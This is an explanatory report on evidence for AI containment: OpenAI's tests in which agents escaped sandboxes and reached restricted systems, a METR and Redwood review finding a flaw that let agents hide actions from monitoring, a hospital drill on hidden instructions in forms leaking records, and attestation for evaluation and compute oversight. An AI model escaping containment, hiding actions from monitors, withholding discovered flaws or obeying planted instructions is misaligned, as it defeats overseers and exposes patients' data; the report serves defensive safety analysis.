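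The agents worked on isolated copies of the research infrastructure. Their goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or communicate with agents they were meant to be kept apart from. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, got past the monitors and taken control of its host, then checked whether the outer layers would keep the agent off the internet.

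These conditions favoured the attackers, so a failed attack is stronger evidence, but a successful one is harder to interpret. In most of the tests of hidden communication, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a method for using it. The results therefore show what a model can do with help, but not how often it would try unprompted.

The agents escaped from virtual machines and found previously unknown flaws in software. OpenAI says it used the discoveries to strengthen its defences. It ruled out only internet routes that were easy to exploit unnoticed, so its case for resuming training relied on the third premise as well as the second.

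The number of tokens measures OpenAI's effort but not how much of the system the agents examined, because an agent can use millions of tokens rereading the same files. OpenAI could measure the agents' thoroughness by planting flaws. If the agents reported 18 of 20 planted flaws, they would probably find most other flaws of the same kind. Planting flaws would also offer some protection against a model that withheld its discoveries, unless the model could tell which flaws were planted.

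A test copy of the infrastructure may lack settings that were made by accident in the real one. Test results also become outdated as new vulnerabilities are found. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI expects future models to find ones that nobody knows about yet. The company has set aside computing power to keep testing.

Human experts can also misjudge the flaws they find. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's engineers discovered two flaws that they at first thought were impossible to exploit, then found a way to exploit them. A safety case that lists a flaw as harmless should explain why nobody could exploit it by combining it with another flaw.

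### What outsiders have confirmed

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. After OpenAI disclosed it, Brotli's developers released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This confirms that the testing found at least one serious problem in real software, but not that OpenAI's boundary now holds.

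Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices supplied by OpenAI and could access internal code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to disclose what it removed.

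METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affect its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this. Their review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the changes that followed the Hugging Face attack. It is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps in the summer, but weak evidence about its containment in October.

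### Noticing and stopping in time

For the third premise, the hospital needs to know what share of the agent's activity is monitored, how often the monitoring recognises a problem, and how long people take to respond. METR and Redwood estimated that 75 to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. A monitor that caught 90% of the problems in the traffic it examined would have caught about 68 to 85% of all problems, if problems were equally common in eligible and ineligible traffic.

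OpenAI has since widened its monitoring coverage and tested its new system on a simulation of the July incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But this is the company's own result, and a system built in response to an incident should do well when tested on it. An attack that its designers have never seen would be a harder test.

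The simulation also tested only the warning, whereas in the September incident the warning came promptly but the automatic stop failed. A useful drill therefore continues until the agent has stopped. The hospital could plant a harmless instruction in a test patient's form at an unannounced time, then record when the alarm sounds, when someone reads it and when the last packet leaves. It should run some drills at night, when fewer people are available to respond.

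The results of those drills determine how much data could leave before a stop:

records lost = records per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop)

In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. If the hospital met the same targets and could stop the agent almost immediately, one session could leak about ten records. If stopping took two and a half hours longer, as it did for OpenAI in September, the total would be 35.

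These figures apply to one session. If 40 doctors use the agent at the same time and all open a standard form that contains hidden instructions, up to 400 records could leak in an hour. A limit of 100 records an hour across the whole hospital would reduce this to 100, though it might interrupt work on a busy morning.

A test can't determine whether 100 records is tolerable. The hospital decides that, though its patients bear the consequences, and stopping the agent doesn't make a leaked psychiatric history private again. The hospital should at least choose a number before it runs the drills, when it is less tempted to pick one the system already meets.

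### A test that neither side can copy

An outside evaluator, such as a government institute, may want to test a developer's model without revealing the questions, because the developer could train on them. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, because someone could steal them if it handed them over.

In Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the nonprofit OpenMined describes a trial of a shared enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. The enclave combined an AMD confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. The trial went as follows:

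1. Each organisation put its private material on its own server, together with an invented version of the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the invented versions, and submitted it with rules on what it could read and release.
3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the program.
4. The enclave proved its identity and received the private material through an encrypted connection.
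5. It ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, erasing what remained.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the steps done by people took up almost all of the time. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a biology data set in place of real secrets. A full evaluation of a frontier model would take longer to review, and lawyers for two organisations with real secrets to protect might also want to read the program.

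The security depends on that review, since attestation wouldn't detect an approved program copying the weights into its results. The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which wouldn't be acceptable for an unreleased model. Trask and colleagues are working on a way to hide it.

If the measurement includes a hash of the model's weights, the institute can use attestation to verify that the approved program produced the results with those weights. To verify that the developer gives its customers the same model, the institute would also need the developer's public service to attest to the same hash, and would have to keep checking it after the test.

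### From one machine to a whole data centre

Gloria Z argues that attestation could let a regulator check whether a company passes every prompt through a safety filter without reading users' conversations. The company would publish its serving software or open it to auditors, who would confirm that every prompt has to go through the filter. The hardware would then confirm that this software was running. Her analysis comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views.

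A regulator would need to establish that a company's declarations about its work are accurate, that the work follows the rules, and that no work has been left out. Attestation helps with the first two, as long as the software is correct and open to audit. It does little to show that the declarations are complete, because the company could start a second VM on the same machine with a different model and no filter, and isolation would prevent the attested VM from detecting it.

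Leaving even 1% of a data centre's capacity undeclared could matter. If the data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that 1% performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about 116 days. A regulator could look for hidden work by measuring electricity use and network traffic, or by repeating a random sample of the declared calculations. It could also require a particular GPU to do a quick calculation on the weights the company says are loaded on it. The GPU couldn't finish in time if it were holding something else. Gloria Z considers these methods promising but says that nobody has a settled design for combining them.

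The regulator also has to trust the chip manufacturers. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run the service that checks an enclave's report, so an evaluator needn't depend on Microsoft or NVIDIA for that step. But the signatures still depend on the manufacturer's keys, and anyone who holds such a key or can certify a new one could forge a report. This risk, modest for a hospital, is serious for a treaty because the inspected country would control the building and might have influence over the manufacturer.

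A health regulator inspecting the hospital would have an easier task. An undeclared VM can harm patients only if it has their records, and the hospital's key server releases those only to a VM that passes its checks. The regulator would have to inspect the key server's rules and its list of past releases, and find out whether anyone at the hospital keeps another copy of the records.
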